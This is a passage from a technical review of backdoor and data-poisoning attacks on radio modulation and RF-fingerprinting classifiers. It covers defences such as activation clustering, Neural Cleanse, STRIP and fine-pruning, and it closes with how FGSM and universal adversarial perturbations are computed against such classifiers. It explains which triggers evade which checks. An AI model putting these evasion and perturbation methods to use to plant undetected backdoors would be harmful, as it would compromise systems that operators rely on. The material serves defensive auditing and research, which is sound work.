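The check also has limits in detecting false labels. QPSK and 8PSK both have a C42 of −1, so separating them requires C40. For 64QAM, C42 is about −0.62, which is too close to 16QAM's −0.68 to tell the two apart in short recordings. In an OFDM signal with 128 equal carriers, C42 is 1/128 of its value for one carrier, so an inspector has to separate the carriers first. In RF fingerprinting, the devices usually share a modulation, and cumulants can't be used to tell which device sent a signal.

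A related measurement can handle frequency drift. *Intelligent Receivers for Electronic Warfare Applications* (2020) multiplies each symbol by the complex conjugate of the one before it, then averages the fourth power of the products. The magnitude of that average is 0.46 for 16QAM and 0 for 8PSK, and a constant frequency offset does not change it.

An inspector can also combine several features. *Modulation Classification of MIMO-OFDM Signals by Independent Component Analysis* (2013) trains a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between classes, on |C40| and C42 at each SNR. An inspector should train such a classifier on signals they generated themselves, because one trained on the suspect data could learn the attacker's false labels. In O'Shea and colleagues' comparison, the best classifiers using hand-designed features performed about as well as the neural network above 5 dB,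 so this check is best applied to strong signals.

### Outlier scores on activations

An outlier score measures how far a value lies from the rest of its group. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu tested one based on the median absolute deviation (MAD) against their own phase-rotation attack. For values X₁, X₂ and so on with median M, the MAD is the median of |Xᵢ − M|, and the anomaly index of a value is

|Xᵢ − M| / (1.4826 × MAD).

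The factor 1.4826 makes the scaled MAD equal to the standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution. Suppose seven recordings have scores of 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 12. The median is 4 and the distances from it are 2, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 8, so the MAD is 1. The score of 12 has an index of 8/1.4826, or about 5.4, while the score of 2 has an index of about 1.3. One extreme value barely affects the MAD but would greatly increase the standard deviation.

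Davaslioglu and Sagduyu consider any value with an index above 2 to have a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. This overstates the evidence against a single recording, because about 4.6% of clean values in a normal distribution also exceed 2. A class with 800 clean recordings would therefore produce about 36 false alarms. If the attacker added 48 poisoned recordings and the test caught all of them, more than 40% of the flagged recordings would still be clean.

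The paper compares the activations of clean and poisoned examples at 10 dB, first with 48 poisoned examples per label and then with 480. The MAD rose with the amount of poison, but with only 48 poisoned examples per label, the difference between clean and poisoned examples was not statistically significant. The attack works with about 100 examples, so an attacker has little reason to use 480 per label, the amount this test detects best. The paper does not report a detection rate or explain how to combine the activations of the 64 units in the last hidden layer into a single score.

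The paper also applies the threshold of 2 to whole labels, which cannot work in its two-class experiment. The median of two values lies halfway between them, so both are equally far from it and have an index of 0.67, whatever the data. Such a test needs several unpoisoned labels for comparison.

Spectral signatures, a method from image recognition, uses all the activations together. For each label, the inspector subtracts the average activation from each example's activation, finds the direction v in which the resulting activations a vary most, and gives each example the score (a·v)². Poisoned examples should score highly if they cause most of the variation. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the preprint of the image attack that Huang and colleagues adapted, tested this defence with 100 poisoned images in the target class. The researchers specified which class to examine and allowed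 135 images to be flagged. The defence found none of the poisoned images in most class pairs and almost half in its best case.

### Clustering the activations

Clustering looks for a separate group of examples within a label. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) introduced the method for images and text. Its premise is that a backdoored network gives clean and poisoned examples the same label for different reasons. For example, the network labels a genuine signal 8PSK because of its 8PSK features, but labels a rotated 16QAM signal 8PSK because of its 16QAM features and the rotation together.

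The defender proceeds as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training recording through it and save the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Separate the activations by label.
4. Reduce each list of activations to a few numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this by keeping the directions with the most variation. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose values are statistically independent.
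5. Divide each label's recordings into two clusters with k-means.
6. Decide whether the two clusters are really separate, inspect the suspicious one, and remove or relabel its recordings before training again.

The fourth step is necessary because distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. In the fifth step, k-means starts with two centres, assigns every point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats until nothing changes. For the values 1, 2, 3, 10 and 11 with starting centres at 2 and 3, the first round groups 1 with 2, and 3 with 10 and 11. The centres move to 1.5 and 8. The value 3 is now closer to the first centre, so it changes groups, and the centres settle at 2 and 10.5.

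K-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the sixth step needs a separate test. Many researchers use the silhouette score. A point's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other points in its cluster and b is its average distance to the points in the other cluster. The value 10 has a = 1 and b = 8, so its score is 0.875. An average score near 1 means the clusters are well separated, and an average near 0 means they overlap.

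The size of the smaller cluster is another clue. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), a study of medical images, ignores the smaller cluster if it contains more than 35% of the class. This avoids false alarms when k-means splits a clean class roughly in half, but it would have missed the poisoned recordings in Huang and colleagues' experiment, which made up 40% of the BPSK class. A defender who always removes the smaller cluster risks discarding the genuine recordings and keeping the poisoned ones. This could happen in Zhao and colleagues' main modulation experiment, where most of the recordings with the target label may have been poisoned.

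Radio data can also form clusters when no one has poisoned it. Each class in RML2016.10a covers 20 SNR levels, and k-means may separate high-SNR signals from low-SNR ones. A defender should therefore cluster each SNR level separately and compare the result with trusted recordings.

### How clustering performed on radio attacks

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu reported the best separation, with 80 poisoned examples. They reduced the activations to two or three dimensions with t-SNE, which keeps close neighbours close. t-SNE converts the distances between activations into probabilities p that two recordings are neighbours, calculates corresponding probabilities q from the points' positions on the map, and moves the points to minimise Σ p·log(p/q). A support vector machine trained on the mapped points then separated clean from poisoned examples with over 98% accuracy, at a perplexity of 30 (roughly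 the number of neighbours considered for each point).

However, the support vector machine learned from examples already labeled as clean or poisoned, and a defender would not have those labels. The experiment shows that the activations contain enough information to find the rotated recordings, but not that a defender could find them. The accuracy also depends on the number of clean examples, which the paper does not give. With 800 clean examples and 80 poisoned ones, for example, calling everything clean would be 91% accurate, and a detector with 98% accuracy could still miss 17 of the 80 poisoned examples.

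Huang and colleagues tested a version that needs no such answers. They applied ICA and k-means to the activations from 150 clean 8PSK recordings, 150 clean BPSK recordings and 100 poisoned BPSK recordings, all at 18 dB. The 8PSK activations formed one group, and the BPSK activations formed two. Over 20 runs, detection improved with longer triggers and hardly changed with SNR. They argue that the method is reliable because the attack needs a trigger of more than about 25 samples to succeed.

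This result is the most encouraging for a defender because the recordings had correct labels and would have passed a cumulant check. But the paper's rule is to suspect poison if a class "can be clustered into two clusters", and the paper gives no threshold for deciding when a split is real. The result also doesn't show whether clustering would detect a much smaller share of poisoned recordings.

Later attacks produced much worse results for clustering. The table gives the figures from each study.

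| Attack | Activations examined | Method | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase rotation | Clean recordings and 80 poisoned ones | t-SNE and a support vector machine trained on known answers | Over 98% accuracy |
| Clean-label | 300 clean recordings and 100 poisoned ones | ICA and k-means | One group for 8PSK, two for BPSK |
| Amplifier | Clean and triggered test symbols | PCA and k-means | Silhouette score of about 0.07 |
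| Explanation-guided | Not reported | Activation clustering | 8.15% detected |
| Random-location | Not reported | Activation clustering | 29.3% detected |
| Input-agnostic | Not reported | Activation clustering | 72.2% detected |

For their amplifier attack, Salmi and Bogucka expected a successful detection to score above 0.4 but obtained about 0.07. However, they clustered test signals rather than the training set that a defender would screen. They also do not say whether they separated the signals by label first. If all 11 modulations were mixed, k-means would probably have grouped the signals by modulation rather than by whether they contained the trigger. Alternatively, the network may have barely responded to such a weak trigger, leaving little for clustering to detect.

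In their explanation-guided study, Salmi and Bogucka do not define the detection percentages or give the false-alarm rate, so the 29.3% for the random-location attack is hard to interpret. If k-means put 30% of all recordings in the smaller cluster regardless of the trigger, that cluster would also contain about 30% of the poisoned recordings. The 72.2% for the input-agnostic attack is more likely to reflect real detection, and Salmi and Bogucka note that clustering was also effective against this attack in the paper that introduced it.

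Image studies show that false alarms can be a serious problem. In *PiDAn* (2022), clustering with a threshold of 0.10 found more than half of the poisoned classes but also flagged about half of the clean ones. Raising the threshold made it miss more poisoned classes. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that the silhouette scores of clean sets and sets containing triggered images overlapped, and that many clean sets scored higher. It tested triggers that work on normally trained models, so its results are weaker evidence about deliberately planted backdoors.

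*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) includes a ready-made implementation of clustering. For images, the software displays the contents of each cluster for a person to inspect. Constellations are harder to judge by eye, but the inspector can calculate each cluster's average C42. If a cluster of 100 recordings labelled 8PSK has the average C42 of 16QAM, that is strong evidence of false labels, which activations alone could not provide.

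### Newer screening methods

Three searches in October 2026 found no screening method from 2025 or 2026 built for I/Q data. The recent general methods are designed to overcome the weaknesses of clustering. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* observes that a backdoored network often produces similar activations for clean and poisoned examples of the target class. It therefore examines how the directions of the gradients with respect to the activations are distributed.

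Security Boulevard's *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data* (2026) describes TellTale, a method presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. It doesn't need a reserved set of clean data, and its developers report detection accuracy of at least 95.52% in all their tests on images, audio and text. They also tested it on a clean-label attack. Of the three data types, audio is the closest to radio, but audio recordings have no carrier phase, so the audio results don't establish whether TellTale would detect a rotated constellation.

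*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* describes a simple way to reduce false alarms. One of its outputs flags an example only if it belongs to a suspicious cluster and its spectral score is in the top tenth of its class. Requiring both conditions can never find more poisoned examples than using either one alone, so this helps when a defender has too many suspects but not when the detector found nothing.

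The 2020 review recommends deep k-nearest neighbours as a defence against some clean-label attacks. The method compares an example's label with the labels of the examples whose features are most similar. Huang and colleagues' attack could evade it if the defender checks only a few neighbours. Their 100 poisoned recordings lie close together in feature space and all carry the label BPSK, so each one's nearest neighbours would have the same label.

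### Data provenance and trusted re-recording

Provenance is the record of where data came from and who handled it. *Toward Polymorphic Backdoor against Semantic Communication via Intensity-Based Poisoning* (2026) lists a traceable data supply chain among the defences against poisoning, alongside checks for inconsistent examples. A useful provenance record for a radio recording includes the transmitter, the receiver, the time and place, who assigned the label and the evidence they used. A checksum taken immediately after recording shows whether the file has changed since.

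These details also make the other checks more powerful. If one volunteer supplied 100 of the 900 recordings labelled 8PSK, the inspector can average C42 over those 100 alone, so that the 800 genuine recordings no longer dilute the effect of the false labels. The inspector can also remove everything from a source that turns out to be dishonest, including poisoned recordings that no test has detected.

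Provenance records do not protect against a dishonest original source, and they may not reveal a trigger that existed before the recording began. In the amplifier attack, the signal already contains the trigger when it leaves the transmitter, so the receiver's records would correctly show that nobody altered the file. The records should also cover labels, so that they can help trace where the false ones came from.

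The surest way to avoid poisoned data is to generate or record new data. DeepSig links to the software that generated RML2016.10a, so a developer can check the code and run it instead of trusting a downloaded copy. For real signals, the developer can transmit known data from their own radio and record it. A receiver taking 200,000 samples per second would record as many I/Q samples as RML2016.10a contains, about 28 million, in less than two and a half minutes. Collecting signals from enough different locations and channels takes far longer.

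If replacing the whole dataset is impractical, a small trusted set can still supply reference values for cumulants and clusters. The developer can also train a classifier on the trusted set and flag recordings whose labels disagree with its predictions. In fingerprinting, changes in the channel will cause many such disagreements even for correctly labeled recordings, as the errors of Sankhe and colleagues' classifier in a second location suggest. Disagreements concentrated in one contributor's recordings deserve more attention than the same number scattered across the dataset.

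The developer should make the trusted recordings over a cable or in a shielded room where possible, so that nobody nearby can add a signal. They should also use more than one transmitter, in case one is compromised. Replaying a suspect dataset through a radio and recording it again is a weaker alternative. The added noise would probably overwhelm Huang and colleagues' tiny disturbance, although they did not test this. Re-recording would not correct false labels, and a rotation trigger would survive if the new channel rotated every recording by the same angle.

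## Testing a trained model, filtering its inputs and repairing it

Someone who downloads a classifier, or pays a company to train one, usually cannot inspect all the data it was trained on. They can still search the model for a trigger, check each incoming signal, or alter the network to weaken any backdoor. All three methods require some trusted, labeled signals, though fewer than training a classifier from scratch.

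Radio researchers have mostly borrowed two tests from image recognition. Neural Cleanse searches the model, and STRIP checks incoming signals. Both work best on a fixed trigger that affects every input in the same way, as some radio triggers do but a phase rotation does not.

### Searching the model for a trigger

*Neural Cleanse*, a 2019 paper on image classifiers, treats a backdoor as a shortcut to the target label. Signals of every kind normally need a large change before a clean model labels them all as 8PSK. If the model has a backdoor with 8PSK as its target, a change no larger than the trigger is enough.

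The defender looks for such a shortcut in three steps:

1. Choose a label and search for the smallest single change that makes the model give that label to nearly all the trusted inputs.
2. Repeat the search for every other label.
3. Compare the sizes of the changes and flag any label whose change is unusually small.

The paper describes a change by a pattern Δ and a mask m. At each position, the mask has a value from 0 to 1 that sets how far the pattern replaces the input x:

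x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

The search adjusts m and Δ to minimise

L(f(x′), y_target) + λ·Σm,

where f is the model and L is cross-entropy. The first term is low when the model gives x′ the target label, and the second keeps the mask small. The researchers adjusted λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images received the target label.

The third step again uses the anomaly index based on the median absolute deviation, applied to the sizes of the changes. Suppose the changes found for 11 modulations have sizes 8, 26, 28, 29, 30, 31, 32, 33, 34, 36 and 38. The median is 31 and the median distance from it is 3, so the label with size 8 has an index of 23/(1.4826 × 3), or about 5.2. The label with the next smallest change has an index of 1.1. The defender flags a label if its index is above 2 and its change is smaller than the median.

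In the paper's image tests, all six backdoored models had an index above 3 and all the clean models had an index below 2. The method also flagged 23 labels that were not backdoor targets in a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels. Chance would produce about that many, because 2.3% of the values in a normal distribution lie more than two standard deviations below the mean. At that rate, the method would raise about three false alarms on a fingerprinting classifier for 130 devices, and would flag at least one label in about one in five clean 11-label models.

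*Pick your Poison* (2023) describes two further weaknesses of trigger search. The search can get stuck on a poor solution and miss a real trigger, and it can find a nearly perfect trigger for a label that nobody attacked. In one image model, the "trigger" for the label "airplane" looked like an airplane. A search for the label QPSK might produce a strong burst of QPSK. The paper proposes repairing a copy of the model and using it to guide the search. A change that misleads the original but not the repaired copy is more suspicious than one that misleads both.

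Neural Cleanse needs a model that outputs labels, so it cannot test a pre-trained encoder directly. The *BadEncoder* paper (2021), which describes an attack on image encoders, applied Neural Cleanse to classifiers built on the backdoored encoders. Every anomaly index was below 2, the threshold for flagging a model, so the test missed all of these backdoors.

### Adapting the search to I/Q samples

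The blending formula suits images because pixel intensity has a fixed range. The pattern can't be brighter than white, so a strong change needs a large mask. I/Q samples have no such limit. A mask of 0.001 with a pattern value of 10 adds 0.01 to a sample, and so does a mask of 0.0001 with a value of 100. The mask can therefore be tiny however strong the trigger is, so comparing mask sizes is of little use.

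A defender can avoid this by searching for an added waveform t directly and measuring its energy:

minimise L(f(x + t), y_target) + λ·Σ|t|².

This search suits the jointly trained trigger and other waveforms that stay the same from signal to signal. It should also find a trigger that works at any position, because that includes whichever position the search ends at.

The change a phase rotation makes to a signal depends on the signal itself, so adding a fixed waveform cannot reproduce it. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, describe the same problem in images, where existing methods searched for a fixed pattern and missed triggers such as a change of artistic style.

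A rotation has only one setting, its angle, so the defender can try angles across the full circle. Testing 100 trusted signals from each of 11 modulations at 360 angles takes 396,000 classifications. If the attacker trained the model to label 16QAM as 8PSK after a 10-degree rotation, the share of 16QAM signals labelled 8PSK should peak near 10, 100, 190 and 280 degrees, because the 16QAM grid repeats every 90 degrees. A clean model may also make mistakes on rotated signals if its training data had a nearly constant phase, so the defender should compare the results with those of a clean model. The defender can use the same approach to test clipping, small frequency shifts and other distortions with few settings.

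Neural Cleanse also looks for one change that works on signals from all the other classes. The rotation attack poisoned only 16QAM signals, and Huang and colleagues' clean-label attack was meant only for 8PSK, so those triggers may do nothing to other modulations. A defender can instead search each pair of source and target labels separately, or 110 searches for 11 modulations. This would take about half an hour at the 14.6 seconds per label that *Neural Cleanse* reports for a face-recognition model, and probably less for a small radio network.

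Noise can cause false alarms. If a model labels most very noisy signals AM-DSB by default, the search at low SNR will flag AM-DSB because the signals need almost no change to get that label. The defender should therefore run the search on strong signals first and treat each SNR separately.

### Checking incoming signals with STRIP

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks inputs while the classifier is in use. The defender mixes each incoming image with other images and sees how the model labels the results. The labels should vary with the added images if the incoming image is clean, but should stay on the target label if it contains a strong trigger.

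They measure this with entropy, which is low when a model is certain and high when it spreads its probability over many labels. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ·log₂ pᵢ.

With 11 modulations, the entropy of a model's output is 0 bits if the model gives one label a probability of 1. If it gives one label 0.9 and each of the other ten 0.01, the entropy is 0.14 + 10 × 0.066, or about 0.80 bits. If it gives every label 1/11, the entropy is log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits, the highest possible value.

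STRIP calculates the entropy for each mixed copy, averages the results and flags the input if the average is below a threshold. The defender sets the threshold using only clean inputs. In one image test, clean inputs had a mean entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so a threshold of 0.28 would flag about 1% of them. STRIP detected all the triggered images at that threshold. It usually mixed each image with 100 others, though 10 were enough for traffic signs.

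The formula measures the model's average uncertainty about each copy, rather than how much its predictions vary between copies. If a model labels 11 mixed copies with complete certainty but gives each a different label, every copy has an entropy of 0, so the average is 0 and STRIP flags the input even though the predictions vary widely. The formula works when mixing makes the model uncertain, as it did with these images. A defender should also average the probabilities over all the copies and calculate the entropy of that average, which is 3.46 bits in this example.

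Even a 1% false-alarm rate may be too high for a busy receiver. If one signal in 10,000 contains a trigger, the filter will flag about 100 clean signals for every triggered one. The operator could wait for several flagged signals from the same transmitter before acting.

### What happens when the defender mixes two radio signals

When two pictures overlap, a person can often still recognise both, and an opaque trigger such as a yellow square remains visible. Adding two radio signals can instead produce something that looks like a different modulation. For example, suppose two BPSK signals are equally strong and their symbols arrive together. If one has its points at ±1 on the I axis and the other at ±1 on the Q axis, their sum has four points at (±1, ±1), which is a QPSK constellation. A model might label this sum QPSK with complete confidence, even though neither signal contains a trigger.

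Mixing can also hide a weak trigger, and for some triggers no mixing strength may work. Even in the samples it altered, the jointly trained trigger had only about one-eighth of the signal's power, so the network might no longer recognise it after a second signal as strong as the original was added. Adding a weaker signal would preserve the trigger better, but a good classifier might then label every copy of a clean signal correctly, so clean signals would also have low entropy.

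Mixing disrupts a rotation trigger even more, because adding an unrotated signal to a rotated one leaves a mixture with no single rotation. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extends STRIP to other kinds of data by changing how the defender alters the input. For text, Gao and colleagues suggest replacing random words instead of mixing. A radio version could replace random stretches of a recording with stretches from other signals. The remaining samples would keep their rotation, although the network might need the whole recording to recognise the trigger.

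STRIP also depends on the trigger working on any input. Gao and colleagues tested a backdoor meant to work on images from only seven of ten classes. The trigger succeeded 98.2% of the time on those classes, but only 19.7% and 12.4% on two of the others. They concluded that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers unless the defender already has examples of triggered inputs.

### Results on radio backdoors

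The table gives the published results for radio classifiers. The entropy gap is the mean entropy for clean signals minus the mean entropy for triggered ones. For the pre-trained encoders, the researchers compared models instead.

| Attack | Who ran the tests | Neural Cleanse index | STRIP result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly trained | The attack's designers | Below 2 | Similar entropies, from 0 to 0.4 |
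| Amplifier | The attack's designers | 0.92–1.13 | Gap of 0.02, below 54% confidence |
| Explanation-guided | The attack's designers | 0.92–1.13 | Gap of 0.02, 54% confidence |
| Random-location | Designers of a rival attack | 1.1 | Gap of 0.05, 60% confidence |
| Input-agnostic | Designers of a rival attack | 2.6 | Gap of 0.8, 95% confidence |
| Pre-trained encoders | The attack's designers | Not reported | Gap of at most about 0.02 |

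Neural Cleanse did not detect the jointly trained trigger on either modulation or device data, with any of the three placements of the altered samples. This is surprising, since the trigger adds the same values at the same positions in every signal and works nearly every time. Zhao and colleagues do not explain how they adapted the search to I/Q samples. A badly adapted search could have missed the trigger, or changes just as small might have been enough to produce the other labels.

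Their STRIP result is also hard to interpret. They say they compared a clean model with a backdoored one, whereas STRIP compares clean and triggered inputs to the same model. With 24 modulations the entropy can reach 4.6 bits, so values below 0.4 mean that the models were very confident about the mixed signals. STRIP can still work when entropy is low, however. In Gao and colleagues' tests, clean handwritten digits had an average entropy of about 0.2, and STRIP still caught over 98% of the triggered ones.

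For the amplifier trigger, Salmi and Bogucka report an index between 0.92 and 1.13 for all 11 labels. These values cannot be the index as *Neural Cleanse* defines it. With 11 labels, the label with the median value has an index of 0. At least six labels must have an index of 0.67 or less. The paper may use a different formula, in which case the usual threshold of 2 doesn't apply.

In their test, Salmi and Bogucka added stored patterns to the received signals. This conflicts with their argument that Neural Cleanse failed because an added pattern cannot imitate amplifier distortion. If the trigger caused the reported success rate of about 95%, an average stored pattern must work on about 95% of signals. Each pattern is roughly 34 dB weaker than the signal, so it would be the kind of small shortcut that Neural Cleanse is designed to find. Either the search missed it or the trigger had much less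 effect than the success rate suggests.

The STRIP result fits the second explanation. Mean entropy was 1.83 for clean signals and 1.81 for triggered ones, so the model treated the two almost identically after mixing. The trigger could have been well hidden, but the same result would be expected if the network had never learned to respond to it. The paper does not give the base of the logarithm. Both values are a little over half the maximum for 11 labels if they are in bits, and about three-quarters of it if they use natural logarithms. The paper also does not define its 54% confidence, which would be close to guessing if it is the accuracy on equal numbers of clean and triggered signals.

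Salmi and Bogucka report the same index range, the same 54% and the same entropy gap of 0.02 in their paper on the explanation-guided attack, even though that attack used a different trigger, longer symbols and a different amplifier model. Identical results from such different experiments would be surprising, so the two sets of figures may not be independent evidence.

The same paper contains the one clear success for the defender. Both tests caught the input-agnostic trigger, with an index of 2.6 from Neural Cleanse and 95% confidence from STRIP. This trigger suits both methods because it does not depend on the signal. Neither test caught the random-location trigger, but that attack was also weaker, so the model may not have contained a shortcut that worked on nearly every signal.

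These are the only two attacks in the table that someone other than their designers tested, and the testers had an interest in the outcome because they were comparing the older attacks with their own. Two searches of preprints in October 2026 found no independent test of these defences on radio classifiers, and no defence from 2025 or 2026 built for such classifiers. The searches were limited, so such work may exist.

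For the pre-trained encoders, Zhao and colleagues compared the STRIP entropies of backdoored and clean models. The backdoored model's entropy was at most about 0.02 lower, and in several cases it was higher. They also tried an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and flags points that are easy to separate from the rest. Adding the triggers raised the share of flagged recordings by 6.4 percentage points on ORACLE but lowered it by 4.7 points on WiSig, so an operator could not rely on this method.

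Neural Cleanse might also struggle with these encoders, because each contains eight triggers. Gao and colleagues point out that its published results only cover models where at most 36.9% of the labels had separate triggers. On one set of ten LoRa devices, the triggers led to as many as seven different labels. If seven of ten labels have a small trigger, none of those triggers is an outlier.

### Repairing or replacing the model

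*Fine-Pruning* (2018) introduced a repair that does not require finding the trigger. In BadNets, some units became active only when the sticker was in the picture. Units like these contribute little to ordinary classification, so the defender can remove them:

1. Run trusted signals through the network and record each unit's average activation in one of the last layers.
2. Remove the least active units one at a time until clean accuracy starts to fall noticeably.
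3. Retrain the remaining network on the trusted signals.

Pruning and retraining each make up for a weakness in the other. Retraining alone barely changes a unit that stays idle on clean signals, so a backdoor can survive there until pruning removes it. An attacker who expects pruning can put the backdoor in units that also process clean signals, but retraining changes those units.

In the paper's image and speech tests, fine-pruning completely removed most of the targeted backdoors. It was less effective against a traffic-sign backdoor for which any wrong label counted as success, where it reduced the success rate from 99% to 29%. When the attacker had prepared for pruning, the rate fell from 90% to 37%.

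The trusted signals must cover everything the classifier has to recognise. A unit that responds only to 64QAM, or only to weak signals, will look idle if the trusted set contains no such signals. The defender should therefore check accuracy for every class and SNR after each round of pruning.

Results on radio are scarce and less encouraging. Salmi and Bogucka name two lines of radio work that discuss fine-pruning, the explanation-guided attack on cloud-stored recordings and Zhang and colleagues' wavelet attack. In the cloud study, the backdoor survived pruning and retraining on Wi-Fi data at the original learning rate and weakened only at a higher one. Zhao and colleagues retrained their pre-trained encoders on clean data, and most of the backdoors survived. They did not try fine-pruning, arguing that the loss of accuracy would defeat the purpose of using a pre-trained encoder.

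Retraining is more likely to work if the new examples activate the backdoor. If Neural Cleanse finds a suspicious waveform, the defender can add it to trusted signals, keep their true labels and retrain on them, which teaches the network to ignore the waveform. But the waveform may differ from the attacker's trigger. In one of the image models, the trigger's mask had a size of 3,481 but the search found one of only 311, so the repaired model might still respond to other parts of the original trigger.

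A defender can try to remove a possible rotation backdoor without knowing its angle by training the model on trusted signals, each rotated by a random angle and kept with its true label. Some 16QAM examples will then have roughly the attacker's rotation but the label 16QAM, which contradicts the backdoor. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu tried random rotations on poisoned training data, where the false labels remained. Trusted data has no false labels, but nobody appears to have tested random rotations on it.

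Replacing the model is the most reliable option if the defender has enough trusted data. VT-CNN2 is small, so anyone with a good dataset can train a new copy. The defender must avoid the suspected source of the backdoor, since a new network trained on the same poisoned dataset would learn the backdoor again. For a large encoder, replacement may mean finding one from another publisher.

If neither repair nor replacement is practical, the operator can run a second classifier from an unrelated source and set aside any signal on which the two disagree. A trigger made for one classifier is less likely to work on both. However, two classifiers that are each 85% accurate may disagree on up to 30% of clean signals, so this method works best on strong signals or as a check on important decisions.

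### An order of steps for an audit

A defender should start with cheap checks and find out how well the tests work before relying on them:

1. **Fix the version.** Compare the file's checksum with the original publisher's and use the same file throughout.
2. **Test it on clean signals.** Measure the accuracy for each class and SNR, and count how often signals from other classes receive each label. This reveals any default label.
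3. **Plant known backdoors.** Retrain several copies of the model to respond to a rotation, an added waveform and a trigger that works on only one modulation. Use these copies, and some clean models of the same design, to check the later tests and set their thresholds.
4. **Try simple distortions.** Vary the rotation angle, clipping level and frequency offset, and look for a setting that sends many signals to one label.
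5. **Search for triggers.** Run the adapted Neural Cleanse search for each label and then for each pair of labels, starting from several random points.
6. **Filter signals in use.** If STRIP caught the planted triggers, run it on incoming signals with a separate threshold for each SNR, and keep the recordings it flags.
7. **Repair or replace the model.** Do this if a test finds a likely trigger, or if a wrong label would be serious enough that the remaining risk is unacceptable. Repeat the earlier tests on the new version.

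The third step determines how much a negative result should reassure the defender. Suppose the defender believes there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor, and the tests catch 80% of the planted backdoors and wrongly flag 10% of the clean models. If the model passes, the chance falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.81), or about 2.4%. If the tests flagged backdoored and clean models at the same rate, the chance would stay at 10% after a pass.

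The lower figure applies only to backdoors similar to the planted ones. A model that passes a search for fixed waveforms may still have a trigger that changes with each signal, and a search at high SNR may miss a trigger that works only in noise. A negative result also applies only to the file the defender tested, so a later update needs a new audit.

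## How these backdoors compare with adversarial examples on image models

A radio backdoor differs from an adversarial example on an image model in both the kind of attack and the kind of data. The table separates these two differences, with a typical result in each cell.

| | Images | Radio signals |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | A yellow square makes a network label 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs (BadNets) | A trigger 19 dB below the signal gives every tested signal the target label (Zhao and colleagues) |
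| Adversarial example | A change of 0.007 in each input value makes a network misclassify a picture of a panda | One waveform 10 dB below the signal halves a modulation classifier's accuracy (Sadeghi and Larsson) |

The success figures in the two rows measure different things. Both backdoors had to make the classifier output a label the attacker chose, while both adversarial examples only had to make it output any wrong label.

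### How an adversarial example is computed

Training lowers a network's loss by adjusting its weights. An attacker making an adversarial example leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one number gᵢ for each input value, which tells the attacker how fast the loss rises as that value increases. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ.

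If no value may change by more than ε, the sum is largest when every value moves by exactly ε in the direction of its gradient. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x* = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)),

where f is the network, x the original input and y its true label. For an input of three values with gradients 0.5, −2 and 0.1 and an ε of 0.01, the changes are 0.01, −0.01 and 0.01, and the loss rises by about 0.01 × 2.6 = 0.026. Each change is tiny, but a real input has hundreds or thousands of values and their effects add up.

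To get a particular wrong label, the attacker replaces y with that label and subtracts the change instead of adding it. Sadeghi and Larsson do this for every wrong label, limiting the perturbation's total power instead of the change in each value. For each label, they repeatedly halve the range of possible strengths to find the weakest perturbation that works, then keep the weakest one overall.

### From photographs to I/Q samples

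Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples for image networks in 2013. In 2015, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which they illustrated with an image of a panda. Later refinements include projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps and recalculates the gradient after each, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen label. In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on most images.

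Radio researchers have adopted adversarial-example methods from image models with few changes. For example, *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) tests modulation classifiers against FGSM, an iterative method with momentum, the Carlini–Wagner attack and a universal perturbation.

Sadeghi and Larsson changed how the perturbation is measured by introducing two ratios, its power relative to the signal's and its power relative to the noise's. In decibels, the second equals the first plus the SNR. A perturbation 10 dB below the signal is therefore as strong as the noise when the SNR is 10 dB, and ten times as strong when the SNR is 20 dB.

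The strongest attack made VT-CNN2 misclassify every signal at all three SNRs tested, with a perturbation about as strong as the noise. The attacker must know the network's weights and the exact recording, including its noise, and add the perturbation perfectly synchronized with that recording.

Sadeghi and Larsson computed a universal perturbation, a single waveform meant to work on any signal. They took the gradient directions for a sample of signals and used principal component analysis to find the direction those gradients have most in common. At a power 10 dB below the signal's, the waveform cut VT-CNN2's accuracy by half. It worked almost as well when they computed it on a different network and shifted it in time at random, so the attacker needs neither the victim's weights nor exact timing.

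In *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019) applied FGSM to a similar network. With the perturbation 10 dB below the signal, accuracy fell below random guessing. Random noise had to be 8 dB stronger than the perturbation to reduce accuracy as much. They added no noise after computing the perturbation, so these results apply to an attacker who can write directly to the classifier's input.

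They also found that longer recordings make a network easier to attack. They trained three networks on recordings of 128, 256 and 512 samples. Without an attack, the network with the longest recordings was the most accurate. Once the perturbation was less than 15 dB below the signal, the order reversed and the network with the shortest recordings did best.

### What happens when the attacker has to transmit

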